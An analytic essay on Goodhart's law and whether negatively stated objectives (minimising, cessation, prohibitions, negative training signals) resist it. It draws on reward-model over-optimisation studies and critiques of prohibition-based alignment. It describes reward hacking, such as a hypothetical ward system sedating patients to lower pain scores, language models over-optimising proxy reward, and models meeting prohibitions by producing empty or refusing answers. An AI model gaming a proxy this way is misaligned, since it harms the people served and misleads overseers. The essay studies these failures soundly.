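# Negatively Stated Objectives and Goodhart's Law

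## How a goal can be stated negatively, and what Goodhart's law is

A negatively stated objective names something bad to reduce, end or avoid, while a positive one names something good to bring about. For a hospital, "no patient is in pain" is a negative goal and "every patient is thriving" is a positive one. The two overlap a good deal but can go wrong in different ways. Some writers hold that negative goals are safer to give to a powerful decision-maker, because harms are easier to identify than benefits and because harm cannot fall below zero. Whether they are right depends largely on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone uses it as a target.

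Suppose a software system runs a hospital ward. It plans the nurses' rounds, orders drugs, sets doses, and decides whom to admit and when to discharge them. The managers tell it to reduce pain. The system cannot observe pain directly, so every four hours a nurse asks each patient to rate their pain from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable), and the system works from those ratings.

An *objective* is the quantity or condition by which a decision-maker ranks outcomes or actions, and here it is the total of the pain scores. The managers care about suffering, and the score is a *proxy* for it, a measurable stand-in. *Optimisation* is the search through the available actions for ones that do better by the objective. At first, the system fixes a rota that made night-time doses late, and both the scores and the suffering go down. If it later finds that heavy sedation lowers the scores, because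 nurses enter a zero for patients who give no answer, the scores will keep improving while the patients do worse. This is *over-optimisation*, which means improving the proxy past the point where the true goal stops improving or gets worse.

Gaps of this kind are common in real hospitals. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) retell a case from England in the 2000s. After the health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances outside. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients the figure was 69%.

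### Four kinds of negative goal

"Reduce pain" could mean at least four things, which can lead to different decisions on the same evening. Suppose the patient in bed 1 of a ward has a broken hip and reports a pain score of 8. Four other patients report a 3 each, so the ward's total is 20. One doctor is free for an hour. She can either give the patient in bed 1 a nerve block, which would bring the 8 to 0, or treat the other four and bring each of their scores to 0.

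A *minimising goal* is an instruction to make the total amount of some harm as small as possible. For the ward, the instruction is "make the sum of the pain scores as low as you can". Seeing the four patients leaves a total of 8 and giving the nerve block leaves a total of 12, so the system sends the doctor to the four patients, and the patient with the broken hip waits. The goal also ranks every other plan the system might think of, and any further reduction in the total, however small, counts as an improvement.

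A *cessation goal* is an instruction to bring a particular harm to zero, after which the goal is complete. A doctor following the goal "Bring the pain in bed 1 to zero" does the nerve block. Once the patient reports a 0, the doctor has nothing left to do under that goal, for the other four patients or about anything else.

With a *prohibition*, the managers exclude certain acts or outcomes and leave the rest unranked. "Never carry out a procedure that causes pain of 7 or more without an anaesthetic" stops the system from ordering a burn dressing changed on an unmedicated patient. It permits the nerve block, it permits seeing the four, and it permits leaving the doctor in her office for the hour. Something else has to choose among these. (Nor is it an instruction to make such procedures rare, which would be a minimising goal again.)

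A *negative training signal* is feedback that lowers the probability of bad outputs without naming good ones. It changes what the system is inclined to do, rather than giving it an instruction to consult. Suppose that during training the nurses struck out every proposed schedule that left someone at 7 or above for more than an hour. The trained system is less likely to send the doctor to the four, since that leaves bed 1 at 8. Other options must become more likely, but the nurses' marks don't determine which. The probability may go to the nerve block, or to moving the patient in bed 1 to another ward.

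"Negative" here describes what the goal names and has little to do with arithmetic. Minimising a harm H is the same as maximising −H, so results about maximising an imperfect proxy also apply to minimising goals, unless it matters that H has a *floor*. The floor is the lowest value H can take, usually zero for harm, and it gives −H a highest possible value, which most quantities that people want to maximise lack.

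### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, was talking about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of it that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property bust would have weakened them anyway, but Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns looked most extreme for the measures banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The line appears in his paper *Problems of monetary management* (1975), and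 he says he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Most people quote a simpler version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's wording is about a statistical relationship that someone tries to use for control. Strathern's applies to any measure, which is presumably why it became popular. Neither version explains why the measure fails, and without an explanation it is hard to assess a claim that negative goals resist Goodhart's law.

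### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) explains mechanisms behind the law. It considers a regulator who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and who selects the states of the world in which M is above some threshold. The relationship between M and G can then break down in at least four ways.

*Regressional Goodhart* happens because the metric is noisy. If M equals G plus a random error, then selecting cases with a high M favors both a high G and a lucky error, so G will predictably be lower than M. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest are not the best. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, while Demski and Garrabrant think it is the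 easiest of the four to overcome. Both can be true, because the gap is always there but anyone who knows how noisy the metric is can adjust for it.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes a proxy to values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Near the ground, wind speed changes with height in a regular way, so an engineer could use height as a proxy for it. Above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, the relationship is different, and the engineer's rule fails however well it fitted the data from lower down. A rule can fail like this because the world changes at a boundary, or because the rule was only ever a rough approximation and its errors become apparent at extreme values.

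*Causal Goodhart* comes from the regulator's own intervention. A teacher who changes the marks in the register raises the metric without improving learning, even if the marks had been an excellent guide to learning until then. This teacher sets the metric directly, but the same thing can happen if a regulator intervenes on a link between the goal and the metric, or on a common cause of both.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with goals of its own. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, mentions that IBM once paid programmers by the line of code. Paying by the line gives programmers a reason to write more lines than the job needs, which makes the number of lines a less reliable measure of their productivity. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such cases as the "cobra effect", after a story, possibly untrue, about a colonial bounty on dead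 cobras that led people to breed the snakes.

Regressional and extremal failures can arise just from using a measure to choose between options, whereas a causal failure requires an intervention and an adversarial failure requires a second party. A goal could therefore be well protected against one kind of failure but vulnerable to another.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, objects that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law at all, and that the list obscures several kinds of failure better described as principal-agent problems. The first objection has some merit, because height predicts basketball ability in the general population just as well after the draft as before it, so no regularity has collapsed. The effect still matters to anyone who acts on a measure, and it has its own literature.

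### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking option should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, or 1.54 if there are ten options, because choosing the highest estimate favors errors that happened to be positive.

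Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the general proof in a single line. Write V for an option's estimate and μ for its true value, and let *a* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the one that is truly best. Then:

V(a) − μ(a) ≥ V(a) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The left-hand inequality holds because *b* is truly at least as good as *a*, and the right-hand one holds because *a* has the higher estimate. The last term averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased and *b* doesn't depend on them. So the first term, the disappointment, cannot average less than zero.

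The optimiser's curse is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 15 well-evidenced programmes with 15 speculative ones. The true effects came from the same distribution, but the errors for the speculative programmes were four times as large. The programme with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative programmes would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

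Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards what one would have guessed beforehand (the prior), and moves it further where the error is larger. In titotal's simulation, well-evidenced estimates keep 80% of their value and speculative ones keep 20%, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 or 50. Choosing by the corrected figures gives the best results in the simulation, but the correction requires knowing how large the errors are. Arbital adds that a wide enough search will also find and exploit mistakes in the prior.

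### When more optimisation makes things worse

The optimiser's curse explains why results disappoint, but not why they should get *worse* as the search goes on, which over-optimisation in the full sense requires. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a toy case to show how this can happen. A language model gives a good answer to a question (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) another 49%, and a bad one (0.4) the remaining 2%. An imperfect scorer rates these 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It scores the rare bad answer highest, but it looks sound because higher scores go with better quality among the answers the model normally gives.

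Now let the model draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The averages come out like this:

| Answers drawn | Average score (proxy) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 50 | 0.633 | 0.582 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

With four draws, the scorer mostly separates good answers from mediocre ones. But the bad answer has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred draws, and the scorer ranks it first whenever it appears.

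Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in real language models. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and whose scores developers then use as a training target. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and its verdicts served to train smaller proxies. As the team optimised against a proxy, its score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. Under best-of-n sampling the gold score followed

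R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α captures the early gain and β the later loss. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting level at α/β. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log *d* in place of the second *d*. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation before the true score suffered.

Gao and colleagues also asked which variant of Goodhart's law made the true score fall. They proved that if the true score is normally distributed and the proxy adds only independent, normally distributed noise, the true score must keep rising with the proxy, but more slowly, so such noise cannot explain the fall. The rate is the true score's share of the total variance, the same discount that gave 80% and 20% for the charities. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the outputs become unlike anything in the reward model's training data.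 In that data, longer answers, for example, really were better. They expected no adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

Regressional Goodhart is mild only when extreme errors are rarer than extreme successes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, in which the metric equals the goal plus an error, but allows the error to be occasionally enormous. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated at the metric's very highest values. Pushing the metric further then does damage, even without a change of regime or an adversary.

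Not every bad proxy produces the textbook curve, in which performance rises and then falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because it still ranks all options correctly. Other proxies lead straight to decline, as seems to have happened in the legal reasoning training run in *Better Call Reward* (2026). Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. If accuracy rose at first, it had probably stopped rising by step 15.

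Updating the proxy may only delay over-optimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates realigned a proxy that predicted only a numerical score, but training over-optimised it again within 200 steps every time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, however, even a little information is enough to build a proxy that improves outcomes.

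How hard a system optimises therefore matters as well as what it optimises for, and the four negative forms differ in how hard they make it optimise. A minimising goal keeps the ward system searching for as long as any pain score is above zero. A cessation goal can be completed. A prohibition only rules out some actions, and another goal has to rank the rest. With a negative training signal, the training process does the optimising before the system reaches the ward. Which of these forms, if any, weakens which variant of Goodhart's law?

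## The arguments for aiming at the absence of harm

People who favor negative goals rely on three claims, each of which would help with Goodhart's law if true. The first is that harm is easier to recognise than good, which should make it easier to measure. The second is that a long enough list of prohibitions leaves only acceptable options, so a bad method of choosing among them would do little damage. The third is that a harm can come to an end, whereas a benefit can always grow, so a system that aims to end a harm could finish its task and would then no longer need a proxy.

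### Harm is easier to recognise than good

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, draws on Karl Popper's philosophy of science to argue that knowledge of what is wrong is more secure than knowledge of what is right. Popper pointed out that one counterexample refutes a universal claim, while no finite number of confirming cases proves it. For example, a thousand patients who feel fine after taking a drug don't establish that it is safe for everyone, but one patient who collapses after taking it refutes that claim.

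That conclusion goes beyond what Popper's logic supports. His asymmetry is between refuting universal claims and confirming them, and it holds whether the claim is about something good or something bad. "Every patient is thriving" is a universal claim, and one miserable patient refutes it. "Nobody will come to harm under this plan" is also a universal claim, so it is easy to show that a plan is harmful and very hard to show that it is harmless, which is what a negative goal requires. Nurses can check every bed and establish that no one on the ward is reporting pain tonight, but no number of checks will establish that a new rota will never hurt anyone. Popper's logic supports dropping plans that fail and continuing to test the ones that survive, but it gives less support to negative goals as such.

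Another argument for aiming at the absence of harm is that people who disagree about what makes a life good usually agree that torture, famine and untreated pain are bad. This agreement may be why several basic human rights are prohibitions. A ward's managers could argue for weeks about what "thriving" means for an 85-year-old with dementia, but they would quickly agree that she shouldn't be lying on the floor.

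Agreement about clear cases of harm doesn't settle borderline cases or cases in which two harms conflict. A dying patient may have to choose between a pain score of 5 while awake with her family and a score of 0 while asleep. Everyone can agree that pain and the loss of one's last conversations are both bad without knowing which is worse. Another patient refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds and dies. Some people would call her death a harm, and others would say that forcing the transfusion on her would have been the harm.

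A goal of minimising harm requires relative weights for every pair of harms, and people can agree that two harms are bad without agreeing on those weights. Their agreement also doesn't protect against a system that searches hard for ways to meet its goal. If the system has to avoid everything that people plainly condemn, any further gains will tend to come from options they haven't considered or can't agree about. Agreement is more useful for prohibitions, since a prohibition can cover only the clear cases.

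### What experts know not to do

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar view by thinking about expertise. He thought that much of what an expert knows is what not to do. Engineers of his day built "expert systems", programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules, and in *Negative Expertise* (1994) he complained that nearly all of these rules were positive, of the form "if X happens, do Y".

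Minsky gave two reasons why such knowledge should matter so much. The first comes from biology, where most mutations are harmful because evolution has already brought each animal close to a local peak of fitness, and most steps from there lead down. The second is efficiency. He thought that good problem-solvers stand out by how few failures they go through before a success, which requires them to keep most bad ideas from occurring to them at all. Someone leaving a room, for example, never thinks of using the window.

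The argument from biology supports caution about things that already work. Most random changes to a well-run ward would make it worse, but quite a few would improve a chaotic one. Minsky said that competence takes both positive and negative knowledge, and he didn't offer the argument as a case for negative knowledge alone.

Minsky also noticed that negative knowledge never shows up in behavior, which makes it hard to give to a machine. A system that learns by watching a good doctor sees which drugs she prescribes, but it can't tell which of the others she ruled out and which she never thought of. Asking her may not help either, since Minsky believed that people are mostly unaware of the mental processes that suppress their bad ideas. Harms could therefore be easy to recognise when they happen but hard to list beforehand, and writing a minimising goal or a set of prohibitions requires such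 a list.

Minsky suggested dividing a mind into two parts. An "A-brain" deals with the world, and a "B-brain" sees only the A-brain and interrupts it when it repeats itself, gets lost in detail or seems to be making things worse. The B-brain can do this without understanding what the A-brain's activity means in the outside world, much as a management consultant can help a firm without knowing its trade. This design is a plausible way to stop unproductive thinking but a less promising way to prevent harm, because a B-brain that doesn't know what a patient is could watch the A-brain smoothly carry out a plan that endangers one and see no reason to interrupt.

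Cheng takes the phrase *via negativa* ("the negative way") from Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and uncertainty. According to Cheng, Taleb holds that when people know little about a situation, removing what is harmful is more reliable than adding what seems beneficial, and he observes that chess grandmasters usually win by not losing. This approach is easier to apply in chess than elsewhere, because the rules define losing exactly and a player has at most a few dozen legal moves in most positions, so ruling out the blunders usually leaves a decent move. A doctor has far more options and no agreed definition of losing. Removing something can also do harm. For example, abruptly stopping a sedative that a patient has taken every night for years may cause seizures.

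### Do enough prohibitions leave only good answers?

Cheng adds an argument about language models to these older ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Cheng thinks trainers should ask "what is wrong with this response?" instead of "which response is better?"

1. Whether one answer is better than another depends on who is asking and why, and on many qualities that affect one another. The right amount of detail depends on what the reader already knows, for instance, which also changes what counts as concise. No finite set of comparisons can capture all this.
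2. Errors are separate, checkable and stable. An answer either contradicts itself or it doesn't, and a checker can find out without knowing what else people value.
3. Each new prohibition removes some answers from the permitted set and never puts any back.
4. After enough prohibitions, therefore, any answer still in the set is approximately acceptable.

Cheng uses the first step to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. Raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that is correct, and a model trained on their comparisons learns to agree. Cheng thinks more comparisons wouldn't help, because agreement is a simple feature that survives when a rater reduces a complicated judgement to a single choice. This explanation has some merit, but a rater who dislikes contradiction could also list the contradiction as an error when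 asked what is wrong with an answer. The negative question therefore removes the bias only where someone can check the error independently of the rater's taste.

The move from the third step to the fourth is the weakest part of the argument. Write A for the set of all possible answers and B₁, B₂ and so on for the sets that successive prohibitions remove. The permitted set after *n* prohibitions is

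Sₙ = A \ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ)

and each Sₙ contains the next one. This is true of any series of exclusions whatever, including a foolish one. For the fourth step to follow, the prohibitions must between them cover nearly all the unacceptable answers and spare some of the good ones, and a shrinking set guarantees neither.

Suppose there are a million possible answers, of which 10,000 are good. Prohibitions that remove 900,000 bad answers and no good ones cut the permitted set by 90%, but nine in ten of the remaining answers are still bad. If the prohibitions remove good and bad answers at the same rate, the good share stays at 1%. Even a high share of good answers may not be enough if the system then picks from the permitted answers using a faulty proxy, like the scorer in the best-of-n example that ranked the rare bad answer first.

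A model can also comply with prohibitions by saying nothing. Cheng's examples are rules against generating malware, fabricating citations, revealing private data and contradicting established facts, and an empty response breaks none of them. Cheng also counts failure to follow a requested format as an error. A rule about format might rule out the empty response, but it wouldn't rule out a correctly formatted apology.

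To exclude the apology, someone has to add a rule such as "do not leave the question unanswered". Applying that rule takes some idea of what a good answer is, which the prohibitions were meant to avoid. Such a rule also allows conflicts. A system can obey all its rules by doing nothing if they only forbid acts, but once a rule forbids leaving something undone, every option may break some rule. The ward system might have to obey "never leave a patient above 7 for more than an hour" and "never give a drug that slows breathing to a patient with failing lungs", and then admit a patient with failing lungs whose severe pain only such a drug would relieve. Cheng calls prohibitions non-conflicting because a new one never permits what an old one forbade. That is correct, but because each prohibition can only remove options, together they can leave none permitted.

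Cheng does have a better reply than the formal argument, which is that a language model doesn't pick from the permitted set at random. It has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing which answers are likely, and when training removes some answers the probability moves to the others. If the others keep their relative proportions, the new probability of a permitted answer *y* is

p(y) / p(S)

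where p(S) is the total probability that the model gave to permitted answers before. Suppose the model answers a question helpfully 60% of the time, harmfully 30% of the time, and refuses otherwise. Removing the harmful answers raises the helpful share to 86% and the refusals to 14%. On a harder question the model might start at 5% helpful, 85% harmful and 10% refusals, and the same cut would produce 33% helpful answers and 67% refusals.

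So prohibitions can improve a model a good deal where it already tends to do well. Where it doesn't, they mostly produce refusals. The good answers come from what the model learned earlier, largely by imitating things that people had chosen to write, and that is positive knowledge. (Real training may not preserve the proportions, either.)

### Are errors really separate and stable?

The second step also has problems. Cheng says that whether a statement is factually wrong doesn't depend on context, and gives the example "Paris is not the capital of Germany". That fact doesn't change with context, but whether it is an *error* to write "Paris is the capital of Germany" does. It is an error in an encyclopedia, but fine as a wrong option in a quiz or in a translation exercise where the original makes the same mistake.

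Safety rules depend on context even more. Reading out a patient's home address breaches privacy if the caller is a stranger but is necessary if the caller is driving the ambulance. The maximum safe dose of a painkiller is routine information for a nurse and possibly dangerous for someone in a crisis. Cheng describes safety violations as a finite list. Headings such as "malware" or "private information" can be listed, but deciding what falls under them requires knowing who is asking and why, which is the same difficulty Cheng finds in preferences.

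A short rule can also require an enormous amount of detail to apply. For "Never state a falsehood," there are infinitely many false statements, and a checker needs to know the truth about everything the model might mention. The description of errors as discrete and checkable fits arithmetic, file formats, and code with pass-or-fail tests. It fits harm to people much less well, although it would be most useful there.

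Cheng's contrast also combines two separate distinctions, positive versus negative and comparative versus definite. "Which response is better?" is positive and asks for a comparison on a sliding scale, while "What is wrong with this response?" is negative and asks for definite faults. But "Is the sum correct?" is a positive question with a definite answer, and "Which of these is less harmful?" is negative and as complicated as a preference. Some of the advantage Cheng sees in negative feedback may therefore belong to definite questions of either kind. One can also turn almost any positive goal into a prohibition by forbidding its absence. Minsky thought such reversals were common in the mind, and suspected that extreme pleasure, which seems wholly positive, is one mental process that has shut off most of the others.

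Cheng accepts a version of the main objection, conceding near the end of the paper that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone are "inherently positive" and may be hard to describe negatively. Cheng therefore proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and continuing to learn the rest from preferences. This division is sensible, but it gives up the fourth step. If helpfulness needs separate training, an answer can violate no prohibition and still be unhelpful, and so not really acceptable.

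Cheng's position paper reports no experiments, but it cites several methods that train models with only negative feedback and perform well. It predicts that more capable models will give shorter and denser answers because they have learned more about what to leave out. The evidence so far is an informal observation that larger models tend to be briefer than smaller ones in the same family, but a company that trained its best models to be concise would see the same pattern. A more direct test would add prohibitions one at a time and have people judge what share of the remaining answers was acceptable after each one.

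### Harm can come to an end

The third claim depends on harm having a minimum of zero. Once the pain score in bed 1 reaches zero, the goal of ending that pain requires nothing more. A goal of making patients flourish is never finished in this way. However well they are doing, more staff, better drugs or a larger computer might help them do slightly better, so a maximising system has a reason to acquire them. On this argument, a cessation goal is safer because it requires a limited amount of work.

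The argument needs three premises: the harm has a lowest value, the system can reach it, and once it does, the goal requires nothing more. The first is true of pain scores and of most things that people consider harms. The second depends on how much the goal covers. A doctor can end the pain of the patient in bed 1 today, but a ward keeps admitting people, so the goal "no one on this ward is ever in pain" would keep the system working for as long as the hospital operates. A goal can be completed only if it limits both whom it covers and for how long. The third premise concerns how the system behaves after it succeeds, and it doesn't follow from the existence of a lowest value alone.

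Buddhism probably has the most developed account of how to end suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* describes freedom from suffering as the main goal of Buddhist practice. The Sanskrit word for suffering, *duḥkha*, covers pain, grief and a more general sense that things are unsatisfactory. It arises because people cling to whatever seems to strengthen their sense of self, push away whatever seems to threaten it, and ignore the rest. Buddhists call these habits of attraction, aversion and indifference the three poisons. Through moral discipline and meditation, a practitioner comes to see that there is no fixed self to defend. The habits then weaken, and once they are gone, duḥkha stops arising.

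Buddhist cessation differs from bringing a pain score to zero. It removes the cause of suffering, so the suffering should not return, whereas a nerve block wears off after some hours. The causes are also in the mind more than in the body, so a person free of aversion might report a pain score of 3 and not suffer from it, while someone with a score of 0 might be lying awake in dread. The process also leaves a living person who no longer suffers. Traditional Buddhists don't regard death as a shortcut, because they believe a person who dies without awakening is reborn and suffers again. The stricter forms of negative utilitarianism, by contrast, count only how much suffering is left.

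Much of Buddhist ethics takes a negative form, but not all of it. Lay Buddhists undertake to refrain from killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and drunkenness. They also cultivate compassion, the wish that others be free from suffering, and lovingkindness, the wish that they be happy. The eighth-century monk Śāntideva wrote that a bodhisattva, someone on the way to becoming a Buddha in order to help all beings, must try to stop all present and future suffering and bring about all present and future happiness. No one could expect to finish that task. He added that a bodhisattva should accept a small pain to prevent a great one and give up a small benefit for a larger one. Scholars disagree about whether this makes him a utilitarian.

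The idea of finishing therefore applies better to one mind than to the world. A practitioner's own duḥkha can end, but the bodhisattva's task covers every sentient being, and in the Mahāyāna tradition Buddhas keep working until all of them are free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who reach freedom go on to act with love and compassion towards others. They have completed one goal, and their actions now have a different motive.

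### An experiment with Buddhist prompts

In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) try to bring some of these ideas into AI through four principles. *Mindfulness* means a system monitors its own reasoning, and *emptiness* means it treats its beliefs and goals as provisional. *Non-duality* means it doesn't draw a sharp line between itself and others. *Boundless care* means concern for the flourishing of all beings, which they include so that an AI will "address suffering rather than simply avoid harm".

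None of these is a cessation goal. Emptiness comes closest in purpose, since it is supposed to prevent an AI from pursuing a single objective without limit, but it weakens the objective instead of completing it. The team's mathematical sketch represents a system's goals as prior expectations, written p(s), and raises them to a power α. Lowering α flattens the expectations, so the system holds to them less firmly and responds more to what it observes. In the sketch, boundless care is a minimising goal, because the team gives extra weight to signals of other beings' distress, which the system then tries to reduce as though they were its own errors.

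Laukkonen and colleagues haven't built such a system, but they tested whether describing the principles to an existing model would change its answers. They took 100 prompts from AILuminate, a collection of potentially harmful requests, and gave each to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in seven versions. One version was the request alone. The others added instructions based on a single principle, on all four together, or on "prior relaxation", in which the model first wrote out its possible biases and the harm its answer might do. GPT-4o also scored every answer from 0 to 100.

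| Instructions added | Average score | Gain | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 | 0.33 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 | 0.58 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 | 0.62 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 | 0.72 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 | 0.77 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 | 0.96 |

The effect size *d* is the gain divided by the typical spread of the scores. The team report the 0.96, and the others follow from their averages and standard deviations. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.96 means the average answer under all four principles scored higher than about 83% of the answers to bare requests. The gain from emptiness alone was not statistically significant.

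It is less clear what the scores measured. Harmfulness counted for only 20% of the total, while wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance together counted for 40%. If the judge applied the weights as instructed, an average rise of 38 points on those three would produce the whole gain even if no answer became less harmful. The combined prompt also told the model to be honest about uncertainty, careful about harm and compassionate, all of which the judge rewarded. The experiment didn't test a prompt of similar length that asked for care and kindness in ordinary language, so it can't show that the Buddhist content caused the gain.

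One of the team's examples shows what the judge was assessing. A student who hasn't studied asks for help to cheat on a test. Given only the request, GPT-4o refused in one sentence. With the boundless care prompt, it acknowledged the student's stress, suggested spending the remaining hours on the most important material or talking to the teacher, and offered to help with the studying. Both answers avoid the harm, but only the longer one helps the student. If this example is typical, part of the improvement came from giving the model a positive goal.

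The effect of such prompts may also depend on the model. Shimo's *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling* describes an informal trial in which three small or inexpensive models received the four principles and then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Cooperation rose from 52.5% to 99.2% in one model, but only from 61.7% to 70.0% in a newer one from the same family. This is weak evidence because each model was run only once. The first model also cooperated in 19 of 20 rounds with an opponent that betrayed it every time, which seems unwise.

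Neither experiment tested the claim that a goal is safer if it can be completed, because no model was given a specific harm to reduce to zero and then observed after it had done so.

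## Whether a goal that can be completed stops optimisation

A cessation goal is supposed to be safer than an open-ended one because the system can finish it. Most of the relevant theory concerns *expected-utility maximisers*. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probability.

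### Minimising harm is maximising its negative

Negative wording makes no difference to an agent of this kind. If H is the total pain on the ward, then E[H | A] < E[H | B] for two plans A and B exactly when E[−H | A] > E[−H | B], so minimising H and maximising −H always favor the same plan. Adding a constant changes nothing either. Suppose the managers would like a more cheerful dashboard and define each patient's comfort as 10 minus the pain score. With five patients, sending the doctor to the four milder cases leaves 8 points of pain, or 42 of comfort. The nerve block leaves 12 of pain, or 38 of comfort. A new drug with an even chance of leaving 0 or 20 points of pain comes between them on both scales, with averages of 10 and 40. (The constant does have to stay constant. The scales can disagree if the system is able to change the number of patients, or to end its own run early and stop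 collecting points.)

Any protection must therefore come from the floor. But comfort on this ward can't rise above 50, and a positive goal with a ceiling like this gives the same protection, so the protection depends on whether the system can fully meet the goal.

### What happens to everything the goal leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a system can always do a little better. They modelled a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, and each feature has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so increasing one feature eventually means reducing another. The robot keeps improving its score on this objective by any available means for as long as it can.

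"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a robot's optimisation of an incomplete objective settles down, every unlisted feature ends at its lowest value. Suppose the robot has settled while some unlisted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly frees some resources without reducing the objective, which doesn't mention the feature. The robot can spend those resources on a listed feature and raise its objective, so it hadn't settled. For example, if a hospital ward's objective lists only pain relief, a nurse could raise it by adjusting a drip instead of reading to a patient.

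Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example. Two features matter, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the value of a state is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources allow only states in which

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before, so it pays to have some of both. The best state has x and y at about 3.32 each, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure and an optimiser maximises x alone. If it starts from (3, 3) and gives up beauty only when it has to, it passes through these states:

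| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Resources used | Value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 16 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 20 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 20 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 20 | 4.25 |

Value rises while there are spare resources and then falls. The last quarter-unit of happiness costs two whole units of beauty, and the optimiser finishes well below the 6 it started with. From (2, 2), however, which is worth only 4, the same final state is an improvement. (Stopping at (4, 2), which is on the way there and worth 6, would have been better still.)

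Driving an unlisted feature to its minimum is therefore not always harmful, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. To show when it is, they add a condition called *compactness*. The condition holds if, for any level of value, moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or takes value below that level, ignoring the limits on how low features can fall. Given compactness, they prove that optimising an incomplete objective eventually pushes value below any chosen level, provided some unlisted feature can fall low enough.

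Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. Compactness holds in the example, yet the optimiser that starts from (2, 2) ends up better off, because beauty can't fall below zero. The condition therefore doesn't establish that optimisation will make things worse. It also excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level. Neth passes x + y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The states keep the same ranking and the optimiser ends in the same corner, but compactness no longer holds.

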